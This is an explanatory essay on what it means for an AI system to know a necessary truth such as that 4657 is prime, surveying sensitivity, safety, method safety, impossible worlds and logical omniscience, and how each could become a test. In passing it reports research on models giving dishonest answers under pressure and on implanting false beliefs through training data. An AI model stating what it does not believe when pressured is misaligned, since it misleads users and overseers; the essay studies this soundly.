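# Checking an AI system's knowledge of logical and mathematical truths, and when the check proves nothing

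## Necessary truths, and what it means for an AI system to know one

A necessary truth is a statement that could not have been false. The theorems of logic and arithmetic are the standard examples, such as that 7 + 5 is 12. A contingent truth, such as that Paris is the capital of France, is true but could have been false. Philosophers have long asked what it takes to know either kind of truth, and researchers now ask the same about AI systems, especially language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The question is harder for necessary truths because a natural way to test whether people know something is to ask what they would have believed if it had been false, and a necessary truth could not have been false.

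The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, and that the proof's 17 million lines of code are too many for any human to check. People who cannot read an argument have to rely on checks of it, and they cannot rely on a check that an ignorant system would also pass.

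### Truth in every possible world

Philosophers usually explain necessity using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. The actual world is one of them, and a world where life never developed on Earth is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) defines a statement as necessary if it is true in all possible worlds, and contingent if it is true in some but not all.

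The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* uses two sentences to illustrate the difference between necessary and contingent truths. Suppose John's only pets are two dogs. Then "all John's dogs are mammals" and "all John's pets are mammals" are both true, and an examiner with an answer key would mark both correct. But the sentence about pets is contingent, because John could have kept a canary. The sentence about dogs is true in every possible world, since nothing could be a dog without being a mammal.

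A reasonable person can be in doubt about a necessary truth, though necessity is easy to confuse with certainty. Most people asked whether 4657 is prime have no idea, although the answer is the same in every possible world. Saul Kripke argued that gold could not have had any atomic number but 79, yet it took chemistry, not reflection, to find the number. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is a harder case. On the usual view, either it or its negation is necessarily true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there may be no way to learn which. Some philosophers reply that the question has no definite answer.

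### True, believed and known

Whether a claim is true does not depend on whether anyone finds out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a coin that is flipped and never looked at. It may be true that the coin landed heads, though nobody can tell. A belief is a commitment the believer makes, and it can be wrong. Someone may believe that 84 is prime, but nobody can know it, because it is false.

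Knowledge therefore requires truth and, on nearly every account, belief. Most philosophers think it requires something more, because a lucky guess can be true. A man who believes for no reason that a coin has landed tails does not know it, even if it has. The additional requirement is traditionally called justification, meaning adequate support for the belief. But justification does not rule out every kind of luck. Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to show the right time. That person's belief is true and rests on the sort of evidence everybody uses, but it isn't knowledge. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963, and no analysis of knowledge proposed since has won wide acceptance.

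The word "know" may also have a looser, everyday sense. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria probably wants the number who would answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. A benchmark score, the share of right answers on a fixed list of questions, measures at most this loose kind of knowledge.

### What a language model's answer shows about its beliefs

A language model is a very large mathematical function fitted to a large amount of text. It takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is", after which most of the probability should fall on "Berlin". A program builds an answer by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the string and running the function again.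 This procedure does not require the model to hold a sentence true before producing it. The same procedure can produce an answer to an exam question, a villain's line in a play or a continuation of somebody else's mistake. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

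Human speech has the same gap. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd as an assertion, because to assert something is to vouch for one's belief in it. The same words are harmless when someone reads them aloud from a worksheet. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on such sentences and found that the models mostly drew this distinction. When the models reasoned before answering, their acceptance of the sentence was 53 percentage points higher on average if the speaker was reading aloud. When asked what a speaker in a given state of mind could say, the models limited the speaker to what the speaker believed. But they did not work backwards from that rule when asked which states of mind could lie behind the sentence. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about sentences and not a requirement on speakers.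 This is a reason not to assume that a model vouches for anything when it says "p".

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it when nothing pushes it to deceive, and if its answers to related questions agree. The researchers then pressured the model to state something else. None of the leading models of early 2025 stayed explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Those models are long out of date, but the result shows that a model can state something different from what it would answer without pressure.

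In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of invented documents to implant false facts. One model, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues treat whether a model believes something as a question of depth. A belief is deep to the extent that the model uses it in distantly related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents other truths. Many of their less outlandish implanted facts did well on all three measures. When the researchers only stated a false fact in the prompt, the model would act on it but often abandon it in a debate.

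*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best evidence that "belief" is a useful word here. It used 500 cases each from screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, Smolin and Wilder put 16 differently framed questions and decisions to a model, inferred a single number from some of the responses, and used that number as a degree of belief to predict the rest. The predictions were good for highly capable models, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 means they rank every pair of cases correctly. Weaker models were much less predictable. So a strong model can have something that behaves like a belief, but it takes many answers to find it. All three domains concern contingent matters, where the patient might or might not have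 had the disease, so the result does not automatically carry over to arithmetic.

### Five definitions of knowledge, and a survey

Whether a model knows a true statement that it believes depends on the definition of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions to language models. Where a definition mentions belief, it means that the model gives the statement high confidence compared with competing statements.

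- True belief, after Crispin Sartwell: the statement is true and the model believes it, in a demanding sense of belief that extends to everything the statement implies.
- Justified belief: the statement is true, the model believes it, and a rationale for the belief is available. Fierro and colleagues credit this to Robert Nozick, who is better known for a different condition, that the believer would not have believed the statement had it been false.
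- Primitive knowledge, after Timothy Williamson: knowledge does not break down into belief plus other parts. In the version for models, the statement simply belongs to the model's "knowledge bank", a component that nobody has yet identified.
- Intellectual virtue, after Linda Zagzebski: the statement is true, and the model believes it only because of a process that aims at the truth.
- Predictive accuracy, after J. L. Austin: the model believes the statement, and the belief leads to mostly correct predictions about relevant matters.

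The choice of definition can change whether a model counts as knowing something. When Fierro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about platypuses, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. By the true-belief definition, this contradiction means the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. By the justified-belief definition it does know, because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation when asked. It also meets the standard of predictive accuracy, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

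They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, who rated a plain-language version of each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" a rating of 1 or 2.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
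| Primitive knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive accuracy | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

When asked whether language models had knowledge at the time, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. These opinions are about the models of 2024 and may well have changed. A more important limitation here is that respondents rated the definitions with one story in mind, in which forensic and DNA analysis establishes that Francis Bacon wrote "Hamlet". Who wrote the play is a contingent matter, and if Shakespeare had written it, the laboratory would presumably have found something else. It is also easy to see what justification or virtue would amount to in that story, but harder in arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that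 most people know that five plus five is ten but would be at a loss to justify it.

### The number 4657

Suppose a system answers "4657 is prime", which is correct because only 1 and 4657 divide it evenly. The system may have reached the answer by trying divisors. If 4657 were a product of two smaller whole numbers, one of them would be no greater than the square root of 4657, about 68.2, so it is enough to try the nineteen primes from 2 to 67. The system may instead have recalled a table of primes from its training text, or it may call every odd number prime.

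These are three methods, a method being the process by which a person or system arrives at an answer, as opposed to the answer itself. The answer is the same each time, and so is its truth. The neighbouring odd numbers show how much the methods differ:

- 4653 = 9 · 11 · 47
- 4655 = 5 · 49 · 19
- 4657 is prime
- 4659 = 3 · 1553
- 4661 = 59 · 79

On this stretch, a system that calls every odd number prime is right one time in five. Its answer for 4657 is true, but it comes from a rule that was bound to be right sooner or later, like the correct time read from Russell's stopped clock. The system could even offer a rationale ("4657 is odd, and odd numbers are prime"), which would satisfy someone who asked for one but didn't check it.

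A check of an AI system's knowledge is a trivial verification if a system that did not know the claim would also pass it. Passing such a check is no evidence of knowledge. For example, an examiner who asks "Is 4657 prime?" and ticks the right answer has carried out a trivial verification.

If the examiner thinks it equally likely that the system tries divisors and that it calls every odd number prime, a right answer leaves the two possibilities equally likely, because both kinds of system are certain to pass. The same question does help distinguish the divisor method from flipping a coin. A coin gives the right answer only half the time, so a pass doubles the odds in favour of the divisor method. Right answers on all five numbers multiply those odds by 32 and also rule out the odd-number rule. Whether a check is trivial therefore depends on which kinds of ignorance the system might have.

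Examiners have a fair idea of how people misunderstand a subject, so they can choose questions that a student with one of those misunderstandings would get wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a benchmark designed for people is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands things as people do. A model that goes wrong in ways no student would can answer a well-chosen question correctly and still lack the concept, so its correct answer doesn't prove that it understands, even if the question is a fair test of a student.

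## Why some conditions on knowledge are met automatically by any belief in a necessary truth

Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief by luck. Since the early 1970s, philosophers have tried to explain this kind of luck by considering what the person would have believed if things had been slightly different. The two best-known proposals, sensitivity and safety, both explain why the person doesn't know the time, but as first stated, neither can show that someone who believes a theorem of arithmetic fails to know it.

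### Sensitivity and safety

A belief is sensitive if the believer would not have held it had it been false. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an extract from his 1981 book, makes sensitivity a requirement for knowledge. The belief of the person looking at the stopped clock is not sensitive. If the person had walked past ten minutes later, when it was no longer noon, the hands would still have pointed to noon and the person would still have believed it was noon.

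Another of Nozick's examples shows why the definition has to mention the method used to form the belief. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, other people would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, so she would still believe it. But she would then be relying on what they said, and that doesn't seem to count against what she learns by looking. The usual version therefore requires that, if the claim were false, the believer would not believe it by the method they actually used.

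Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, argues that there is no good place in this sentence to mention the method. If it goes in the "if" part, the false case must be one where the person uses the same method. A man who drops a bag down a very reliable rubbish chute would then not count as knowing that it has reached the basement, because if he had dropped it and it had stuck, he would still have believed it was there. If the method goes in the "then" part, a grandmother whose eyesight is too poor to tell the sick from the healthy would have a sensitive belief, because in the false case she would have relied on her relatives rather than her eyesight.

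Ernest Sosa proposed safety in 1999 as a rival to sensitivity. A belief is safe if the believer would hold it only if it were true or, more loosely, if the believer could not easily have been wrong. A belief can be safe without being sensitive, although the two conditions sound equivalent. An example is the belief that one is not a brain in a vat being fed false experiences by a computer. It is not sensitive, because a brain in a vat would believe it too. But it is safe if nothing like such a vat could easily have existed.

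Both conditions depend on what "if it were so" means. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis worked out the standard reading, which orders possible worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the closest worlds where I strike it, even if it is wet in more distant worlds. Lewis counts "if A were so, B would be so" as true if A is true in no possible world, or if some world where A and B are both true is closer to the actual one than any world where A is true and B is not.

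### Why every belief in a necessary truth passes

Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity Actually*, describes a man, Will, who believes that 4657 is prime solely because a wildly unreliable guru told him so. Will plainly doesn't know it. His belief is nevertheless sensitive:

1. A necessary truth is true in every possible world, so 4657 is prime in every possible world.
2. Will's belief is sensitive if, in the closest worlds where 4657 is not prime, he does not believe on the guru's word that it is.
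3. By step 1 there are no worlds where 4657 is not prime, near or far.
4. There is therefore no world in which Will believes the claim falsely, and by the first part of Lewis's definition the conditional is true.

His belief is also safe:

1. Will's belief is safe if 4657 is prime in all the nearby worlds in which he believes that it is.
2. It is prime in every world, and so in those.

Neither derivation uses any fact about Will or the guru, so the same steps work for any necessary truth and any way of coming to believe it, including tossing a coin. Sensitivity and safety are trivial verifications here, because someone who knew no arithmetic would pass. Lewis's definition also makes "if 4657 were not prime, Will would still believe that it was" true, because it makes every conditional with an impossible "if" part true. The definition therefore does not distinguish Will from someone who has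 tried all nineteen possible divisors.

One response is to apply the conditions only to contingent truths, as the philosopher Duncan Pritchard did in his earlier work on safety. In *Global Safety*, Hirvelä (2019) objects that some contingent truths cause the same difficulty, using a case from John Greco. Fred is colour-blind and believes that the frog in front of him is green. Because of their evolutionary history, all the frogs in the area are green, and no others could easily have got there. Fred's belief is true in every nearby world, so it is safe, though he can't tell green from red. Sensitivity handles this case better because it depends on what Fred would believe in the nearest world where the frog is another colour, however distant that world is. He would still believe the frog was green, so his belief is not sensitive. Sensitivity fails as a test only when there is no world where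 the belief is false.

### What adherence adds

As Blome-Tillmann points out, Nozick knew that any belief in a necessary truth meets his condition automatically. He also had a second condition, adherence, which requires that if the claim were true, the person would believe it. This requires more than a true belief, because the person must also believe the claim in nearby worlds where it is true.

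Nozick illustrates the difference with a man floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. The belief is true, and it is sensitive, since he would not have it if he were not in the tank. But the psychologists could just as easily have given him the opposite belief. In many nearby worlds he is in the tank and does not believe it, so adherence fails, which explains why he does not know.

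A necessary truth is true in every nearby world, so adherence requires only that the person believe it in all of them. Will fails this condition if his guru says whatever comes into his head, because the guru could easily have said something else, and Will would not have believed that 4657 is prime. But adherence measures how firmly a belief is held, and people can hold a belief firmly for bad reasons. A follower who never doubts a guru with a fixed doctrine about 4657 would satisfy adherence. So would a system that calls every odd number prime, since it would give the same answer about 4657 whenever anyone asked.

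The adherence condition may also be too strict. Nozick uses it to explain a case from Gilbert Harman, in which newspapers report a dictator's death and later editions falsely deny it. Nozick says that a man who has seen only the first report doesn't know the dictator is dead, because he would have believed the denials if he had seen them. By the same reasoning, a mathematician with a correct proof would not know the theorem if she had happened to miss a mistaken refutation that would have persuaded her. In *Saving Sensitivity*, Topey finds compelling reason to deny that adherence matters to knowledge at all, and cites Sosa and Kripke among its critics.

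### "Actually", and "or 4657 is prime"

Blome-Tillmann argues that the problem also affects the everyday examples that first made sensitivity attractive. If this is right, a defender of sensitivity cannot answer the problem by treating mathematics as a special case.

In one example, Hannah turns on her television to watch the Wimbledon men's final and sees Roger Federer win match point. A technical fault has interrupted the live broadcast, and the BBC is showing last year's final. Federer has just won this year's final too. Hannah's belief that he has just won is true and justified, but she doesn't know it, and sensitivity seems to explain why. If he had lost, she would have watched the same recording and believed the same thing.

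Now suppose Hannah says "Federer actually just won the men's final." Lewis pointed out that in one of its senses "actually" refers to the speaker's world, much as "here" refers to the speaker's place. If Hannah's world is called @, her sentence means that Federer won in @. He lost in some other worlds, but that does not change what happened in @, so it is true in every world that he won in @. Hannah's new belief is therefore in a necessary truth, which makes it automatically sensitive.

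Yet Hannah is no better informed than before. Both beliefs are true by the same luck, so the same thing should explain her ignorance in both cases. Sensitivity can't explain it in the second case, so Blome-Tillmann doubts that it does in the first. He makes the same argument about a man who believes, from the odds alone, that his lottery ticket has lost. Putting "actually" in front of any contingent truth makes it a necessary one.

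Describing Hannah's method more carefully does not help, because there is no world where the claim is false. A more promising reply is that the English word "actually" does not work as Lewis thought, as some philosophers of language have argued. Blome-Tillmann answers that he can define a technical symbol that does work that way. He admits that this invites further replies, for instance that ordinary people never believe anything containing such a symbol, but he does not pursue them.

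His second example needs no special word. From "Federer just won the men's final," Hannah may infer "Federer just won the men's final or 4657 is a prime number." Because 4657 is prime, the whole statement is necessarily true, so her belief in it is sensitive. But she doesn't know whether 4657 is prime, and believes the statement only because of the old recording.

*Sensitivity*, a chapter of the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, contains a principle that would deal with this, though it belongs to a different dispute, about whether people know everything they correctly deduce from what they know. The principle holds that someone who infers "p or q" from p knows it on that basis only if their belief in p is sensitive. Hannah's belief that Federer won is not sensitive, so she does not know the longer statement either. However, the principle treats logically equivalent statements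 differently. "Either p or q" falls under the special rule, while "it is not the case that both p and q are false" falls under the ordinary one, and the chapter concedes that this may look ad hoc. The principle also does not help with the "actually" case, where Hannah infers nothing from one half of an "or", and it does not affect Will's belief about 4657.

Keith DeRose has defended a weaker claim, that people tend to deny knowledge when a belief is insensitive. This claim allows exceptions, but DeRose says that counterexamples are especially damaging if they closely resemble the cases the theory was meant to explain, and the Hannah case with "actually" is nearly identical to the one without it.

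### Judging the method instead of the belief

The most popular fix keeps the safety condition but applies it to more than one belief. Mark Sainsbury suggested it in 1997, and Timothy Williamson, Nenad Miščević and Pritchard have all adopted some form of it. Pritchard considers someone who decides by tossing a coin that 2 + 2 = 4. That belief could not have been false, but the coin could easily have led the same person to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. On this version, a belief is safe only if the same method could not easily have led the believer to a false belief about this or anything else relevant. Miščević's version focuses on the person's stability, meaning that they reach the same answer in most nearby worlds where they think about the question slightly differently.

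Will now fails, because his guru might easily have told him that 4659 is prime. Hannah fails with or without "actually", since watching that broadcast would have given her a false belief if Federer had lost.

A system that calls every odd number prime also fails. Of the 50 odd numbers between 4600 and 4700, only 12 are prime, including 4657, so the rule gives a false answer for the other 38. A system that divides each number by every prime up to its square root gives no false answers in this range, provided it does the divisions correctly.

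Blome-Tillmann tries applying the same idea to sensitivity, with a condition that the believer could not easily have formed an insensitive belief by the same method. The condition gives the right results, but he points out that they come from safety and that sensitivity contributes nothing. A false belief is always insensitive, because the closest world where the claim is false is the believer's own world, where the person believes it. Hannah could easily have formed an insensitive belief only because she could easily have formed a false one.

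The repair requires a way to specify which method a person used, and this has proved hard to find. One could describe the odd-number system's method as "call every odd number prime" or as "answer 'prime' when the number is 4657". Under the second description, the method never gives a wrong answer. Hirvelä illustrates how a description can be too narrow with a bowl of fruit in which only the apples are real and the rest are convincing plastic. Sofia points at an apple and believes it is one. If her method is "looking at something that resembles an apple", she could not have been mistaken using it, yet she was lucky not to have pointed at a plastic orange. But if her method is "using her eyes", the plastic oranges would also stop her from knowing that there is a bowl on the table.

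Williamson limits the relevant beliefs to those "close" to the one in question. Hirvelä finds no reading of "close" that works for arithmetic. It can't mean "true in some nearby world", because no false statement of arithmetic is true in any possible world. Ball (2016), in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, proposes the more definite condition that the believer could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. This works well for Hirvelä's example of Paige, who multiplies 12 by 13 on a broken calculator that displays random numbers. It shows 156, which is right, but it could as easily have shown 146 for the same question.

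Ball's condition works less well for the odd-number system. The question "Is 4657 prime?" has only two answers, and the system would always choose the true one. Ball's condition would therefore count its answer as safe unless the question were wider, such as which numbers in a list are prime. In Hirvelä's similar solution, the width of the question depends on what the person is trying to find out. He also requires the belief to come from a disposition to get such matters right across a whole field, which the odd-number rule is not. Without that second requirement, an examiner could make the system look knowledgeable by asking it about only one number.

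In *Against global method safety*, Bernecker worries instead that the repair demands too much. For instance, a method may have only one possible result, leaving no similar claims the person could know by it. Zhao, in separate work on safety, treats the choice of relevant claims as an open question.

### The 8-ball that is always right

The most serious objection from the other side also relies on a method with only one kind of result. *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths* (Collin 2018) describes a man, Gullible Joe, who forms beliefs by shaking a lucky 8-ball, a toy that displays messages. This one displays only necessary truths that people had to discover by investigation, such as that water is H₂O. Joe knows nothing about where the ball came from and believes whatever it shows him.

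Joe's method has never produced a false belief and never could, so it rates as highly as possible when we judge the method, but he still doesn't know that water is H₂O. Pritchard's coin was a convenient example because a coin can land the other way. Collin argues that a belief can be true by luck even if both the method and its results are completely stable.

A defender of method safety might point out that if the manufacturer could easily have printed false messages in the ball, there are nearby worlds where Joe reads a falsehood, so his belief is not safe after all. Collin therefore has to suppose that the messages could not easily have been different, even though nothing connects them to the facts. This supposition is odd but coherent, since a manufacturer might be obsessed with certain sentences for reasons unrelated to their truth. Collin also allows that if knowledgeable people had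 designed the ball to be accurate, someone aware of this could learn from it.

Kelly Becker tries to handle lucky true beliefs in mathematics by adding a requirement of reliability. He compares a gifted student, who always chooses sound procedures, with a careless one who adopts a sound procedure on a whim. The careless student's way of choosing is fleeting, and fleeting methods generally produce many errors. This is sensible for the two students, but Collin replies that Joe's reliance on the ball need not be fleeting, since he may consult it every day of his life. Blome-Tillmann adds that if reliability could explain the lucky cases, Becker would no longer need sensitivity. But reliability can't explain all of them, because someone who believes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost is nearly always right.

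Collin gives another example, in which the believer does nothing wrong, in case Joe's gullibility seems to be the real problem. A machine tests people's DNA and reports who their parents are. It carries out a perfectly accurate check for everybody except one man, Discerning Joe. It is programmed to report, without checking, that his parents are cousins, which they are. If people could not have had different parents, as Kripke argued, this is a necessary truth. Discerning Joe has used the machine competently and has good reason to trust it. Collin argues that Discerning Joe's belief satisfies even Hirvelä's demanding version of safety, although it is true only by luck.

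### Impossible worlds

The derivation of trivial sensitivity assumed that 4657 is prime in every world. Some philosophers reject this assumption because they also consider impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. If impossible worlds count, some counterpossibles ("if it were so" statements whose "if" part is impossible) are true and others are false. Melchior (2020), in *Sensitivity, safety, and impossible worlds*, finds the repairs that stay within the standard reading unsatisfactory and uses Daniel Nolan's 1997 account of counterpossibles.

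Applied to Will, the idea seems to show that his belief is not sensitive, because in the closest impossible world where 4657 is not prime, the guru says what he says in ours and Will believes him. Safety is harder to assess. It concerns only nearby worlds, so impossible worlds affect it only if some of them count as near. If worlds where arithmetic fails are always far away, Will's belief remains safe.

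Williamson has long resisted this approach and holds that all counterpossibles are true. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he gives an arithmetical reason to doubt the approach. Suppose 5 + 7 were 13. Then 5 + 6 would be 12, and repeatedly subtracting 1 would give 0 = 1, so someone who had given no right answers would have given one. People who think they can imagine one false sum being true while everything else stays the same haven't worked out enough of the consequences.

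Franz Berto defends impossible worlds against Williamson and Kit Fine in *Impossible worlds are here to stay*. He and Mark Jago have used "open" worlds, in which the consequences of a truth need not be true. In an open world, 5 + 7 can be 13 without 0 being 1. Berto also remarks that Williamson accepts some of the same uses of impossible worlds under the name "pseudo-worlds".

Open worlds stop the error from spreading, but they make it harder to say which world is closest. Suppose a computer tries every possible divisor of 4657 and finds none. In one impossible world, 4657 has a divisor and the computer finds it. In another, 4657 has a divisor but the circuits behave exactly as they do here, so the computer still reports a prime. The computer's answer is sensitive only if the first world is closer. We can't use arithmetic to decide, since both worlds violate it, and the second seems closer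 to ours physically. But if the second is closer, honest calculation is no more sensitive to the truth than the guru is.

### Ways the world might be

Collin thinks the trouble arises because sensitivity and safety are defined in terms of ways the world might have been. He would replace these with epistemic possibilities, the ways the world might be for all the believer can tell. The product of 56 and 83 is 4648 and could not have been anything else, but for someone who has not worked it out, it might be 4642. If that person tosses a coin between the two answers and gets 4648, they are lucky because they had not ruled out 4642.

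Following David Chalmers, Collin builds these possibilities out of descriptions, which he calls scenarios. A complete scenario settles every question one way or the other. It need not describe a world that could have existed. The difficult part is to decide which scenarios count for a given person:

- If they are all those compatible with what the person knows, the definition of knowledge becomes circular.
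- If they are only those that a perfect reasoner could not exclude, then 56 × 83 = 4642 is already out, and the coin-tosser's answer again counts as safe.
- Collin settles on those that the person has not in fact ruled out by reasoning alone.

He then restates both conditions. A belief is sensitive in the new sense if, in the closest scenario where it is false, the person does not hold it by the same method. Gullible Joe's belief is not sensitive in this sense, because in the closest scenario where water is not H₂O the 8-ball still displays "water is H₂O".

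Collin needs a new measure of distance for safety, because scenarios where water is something other than H₂O might all be remote. He starts from a partial description that includes only how the person formed the belief. A scenario is more distant if it contradicts this description, but not if it only fills in details the description leaves open. The description of Joe's method includes the ball and its message, but not what water is made of. A scenario where water is XYZ is therefore as near as one where it is H₂O, so Joe could easily have been wrong. Someone who learns chemistry from a good textbook is in a better position, because the book is based on the work of people who found out what water is. If water had turned out to be XYZ, the textbook would have contained that instead.

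This handles the 8-ball better than any of the other repairs. It also suits the odd-number rule, which takes account of the last digit of 4657 but nothing that bears on its other divisors. Topey accepts a similar idea, at least for people wondering whether their own beliefs are true by luck. For them, he says, the relevant worlds are the ones they cannot definitively rule out, including impossible ones. He leaves open whether knowledge requires this kind of sensitivity, but thinks justification may.

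Collin says that a working calculator tracks the facts about multiplication, so in the closest scenario where 12 × 13 is not 156, it would still display the right answer. A few pages later, he says that people would go on believing in mathematical objects even if those objects did not exist, because they have no causal powers. It isn't obvious that both claims can be true. If the absence of numbers would make no difference to people's brains, a different product would seem to make no difference to a calculator's circuits. He could reply that whether numbers exist is a separate question from what they multiply to, but he would then need to explain why a calculator's output depends on what they multiply to.

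The other difficulty is that the new conditions, like the old ones, are met automatically when someone has proved a theorem. They have ruled out its falsity by reasoning, so there is no scenario left open to them where it is false. Collin accepts that knowledge gained by reasoning alone needs its own account, and expects it to come as a separate step. But the hard cases in mathematics are often about whether the reasoning was good. Miščević describes Jane, who makes two mistakes in a calculation that cancel each other out. Collin says that Jane is not really justified, because she can't have understood her own calculation. This may be right, but it is a judgement about her reasoning and doesn't depend on sensitivity or safety.

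### A separate account for logic

Sherrilyn Roush, who has defended a theory of knowledge like Nozick's, is not surprised that necessary truths need a different treatment. Blome-Tillmann quotes her as saying that necessary truths differ from empirical ones, so the responsiveness that knowledge requires "takes a different form" for them. He replies that this is a false contrast, because some necessary truths are empirical. For example, it is a necessary truth that Federer actually won, but people learn it by watching tennis.

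His reply shows that the special treatment should not depend on whether a truth is necessary or contingent. The reply is less damaging if the treatment covers only what people establish by reasoning, such as theorems of logic and arithmetic, because nobody establishes the result of a tennis match that way. Even then, the treatment would have to depend on how the person came to believe the statement as well as on the statement itself. "Federer just won or 4657 is prime" can be established by arithmetic, but Hannah came to believe it by watching television.

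Blome-Tillmann also considers an account inspired by Roush's work, on which a person knows a claim only if they base it on another true belief that entails it and is itself sensitive. This condition is too easy to meet for a necessary truth, because on the standard definition one statement entails another if there is no world where the first is true and the second false, so every statement entails a necessary truth. The lottery player can base "my ticket is actually not a winner" on his sensitive belief that "the odds of its winning are tiny", which entails the conclusion because the conclusion is a necessary truth. He meets the condition, so it cannot explain why he doesn't know that he has lost. An account for theorems would need a narrower definition of entailment that requires the person to be able to follow the steps from one statement to the other.

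### Which repairs could become tests of a machine

Judging the method translates most directly into a test. An examiner picks other questions to which the system would apply the same method and counts the errors. Suppose the examiner draws five different odd numbers at random from those between 4600 and 4700 and asks whether each is prime. A system that calls every odd number prime gets all five right only about once in 2,700 attempts. But a method that errs on one question in a hundred would get all five right about 95% of the time, so detecting a rare fault takes many more questions. The examiner also has to assume that the system uses the same method throughout, an assumption that experiments varying the questions put to a model are meant to test.

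Asking a system the same question on many occasions is an easy way to test for adherence and Becker's stability. This detects guessing, but the odd-number rule and the 8-ball would pass every time.

Impossible worlds don't provide a test, because nobody can put a machine in a world where 4657 is composite and see what it answers. An examiner can ask a language model to suppose that 4657 is composite and reason from there, but the result would show how the model handles a supposition, not what it would have believed in such a world. With a contingent fact, the examiner can, for instance, move the hands of a clock and see whether the machine's report changes.

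An examiner can test Collin's version if they can see the method as well as the answers. They list what the method takes into account and check whether any of it bears on the truth of the claim. For a program that tries divisors, the list contains nineteen nonzero remainders, which together show that 4657 is prime. If the program only looks the answer up, the examiner has to trace who stored it and whether that person had worked it out, as they would to tell a good textbook from the 8-ball.

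The DNA machine example shows why this can matter even after a long run of good results. The machine's report to Discerning Joe came from a separate instruction, so its reports to other people are not evidence about his. An examiner who tested it on a thousand other people would find every report correct and would naturally trust Joe's as well. The examiner would have to read the program to discover the separate instruction.

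## Theories on which every necessary truth is already known, and computational replacements

Sensitivity and safety do not exclude people who believe a theorem for bad reasons. The standard formal theories of knowledge and belief have a worse problem, because they imply that everyone knows every theorem, even those they have never heard of. A theory that measures knowledge by information implies the opposite, that nobody knows any theorem. This is one reason computer scientists have tried to define knowledge by what a person or machine can compute.

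### How everyone comes to know every theorem

Jaakko Hintikka founded the modern logic of knowledge in 1962. His basic assumption was that describing what people know or believe divides the possible worlds into those compatible with that knowledge or belief and those that are not (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*). A person knows a statement if it is true in every world compatible with their information.

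The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in the yard but can't tell whether there is a dog there too. Two kinds of world fit her information, one with both animals and one with only the hen. Zoe knows the hen is in the yard because it is there in both kinds of world, but she doesn't know whether the dog is, because it is there in only one.

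But 4657 is also prime in both, so by the same rule Zoe knows that it is prime, even if nobody has ever told her what a prime number is. She also knows everything that follows from what she knows, because a consequence is true wherever the statements it follows from are true. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in every model of this type, people know all logical truths and all consequences of what they know, whichever worlds count as compatible with their information. Changing which worlds count can remove other principles, such as the one that people who know something always know that they know it, which logicians dispute.

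Robert Stalnaker went further than Hintikka by identifying what a sentence says with the set of worlds where it is true. Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker’s theory of belief ascriptions*, shows how omniscience follows. Applied to 4657, the argument is:

1. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds say the same thing.
2. "Paris is the capital of France" is true in the same worlds as "Paris is the capital of France and 4657 is prime", because the added part is true everywhere.
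3. Anyone who believes the first therefore believes the second.
4. Anyone who believes two things joined by "and" believes each of them, and so believes that 4657 is prime.

The argument works for any belief, not only the one about Paris, so on this theory anyone who believes anything believes every necessary truth. It also follows that nobody believes a necessary falsehood. A sentence that is true in no world has every sentence as a consequence, so someone who believed that 4659 is prime would believe everything, and nobody does. As Speaks says, the theory implies that no one has ever held a false mathematical belief. Anyone who accepted the theory would therefore have no reason to test a person's arithmetic.

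### Stalnaker's defence

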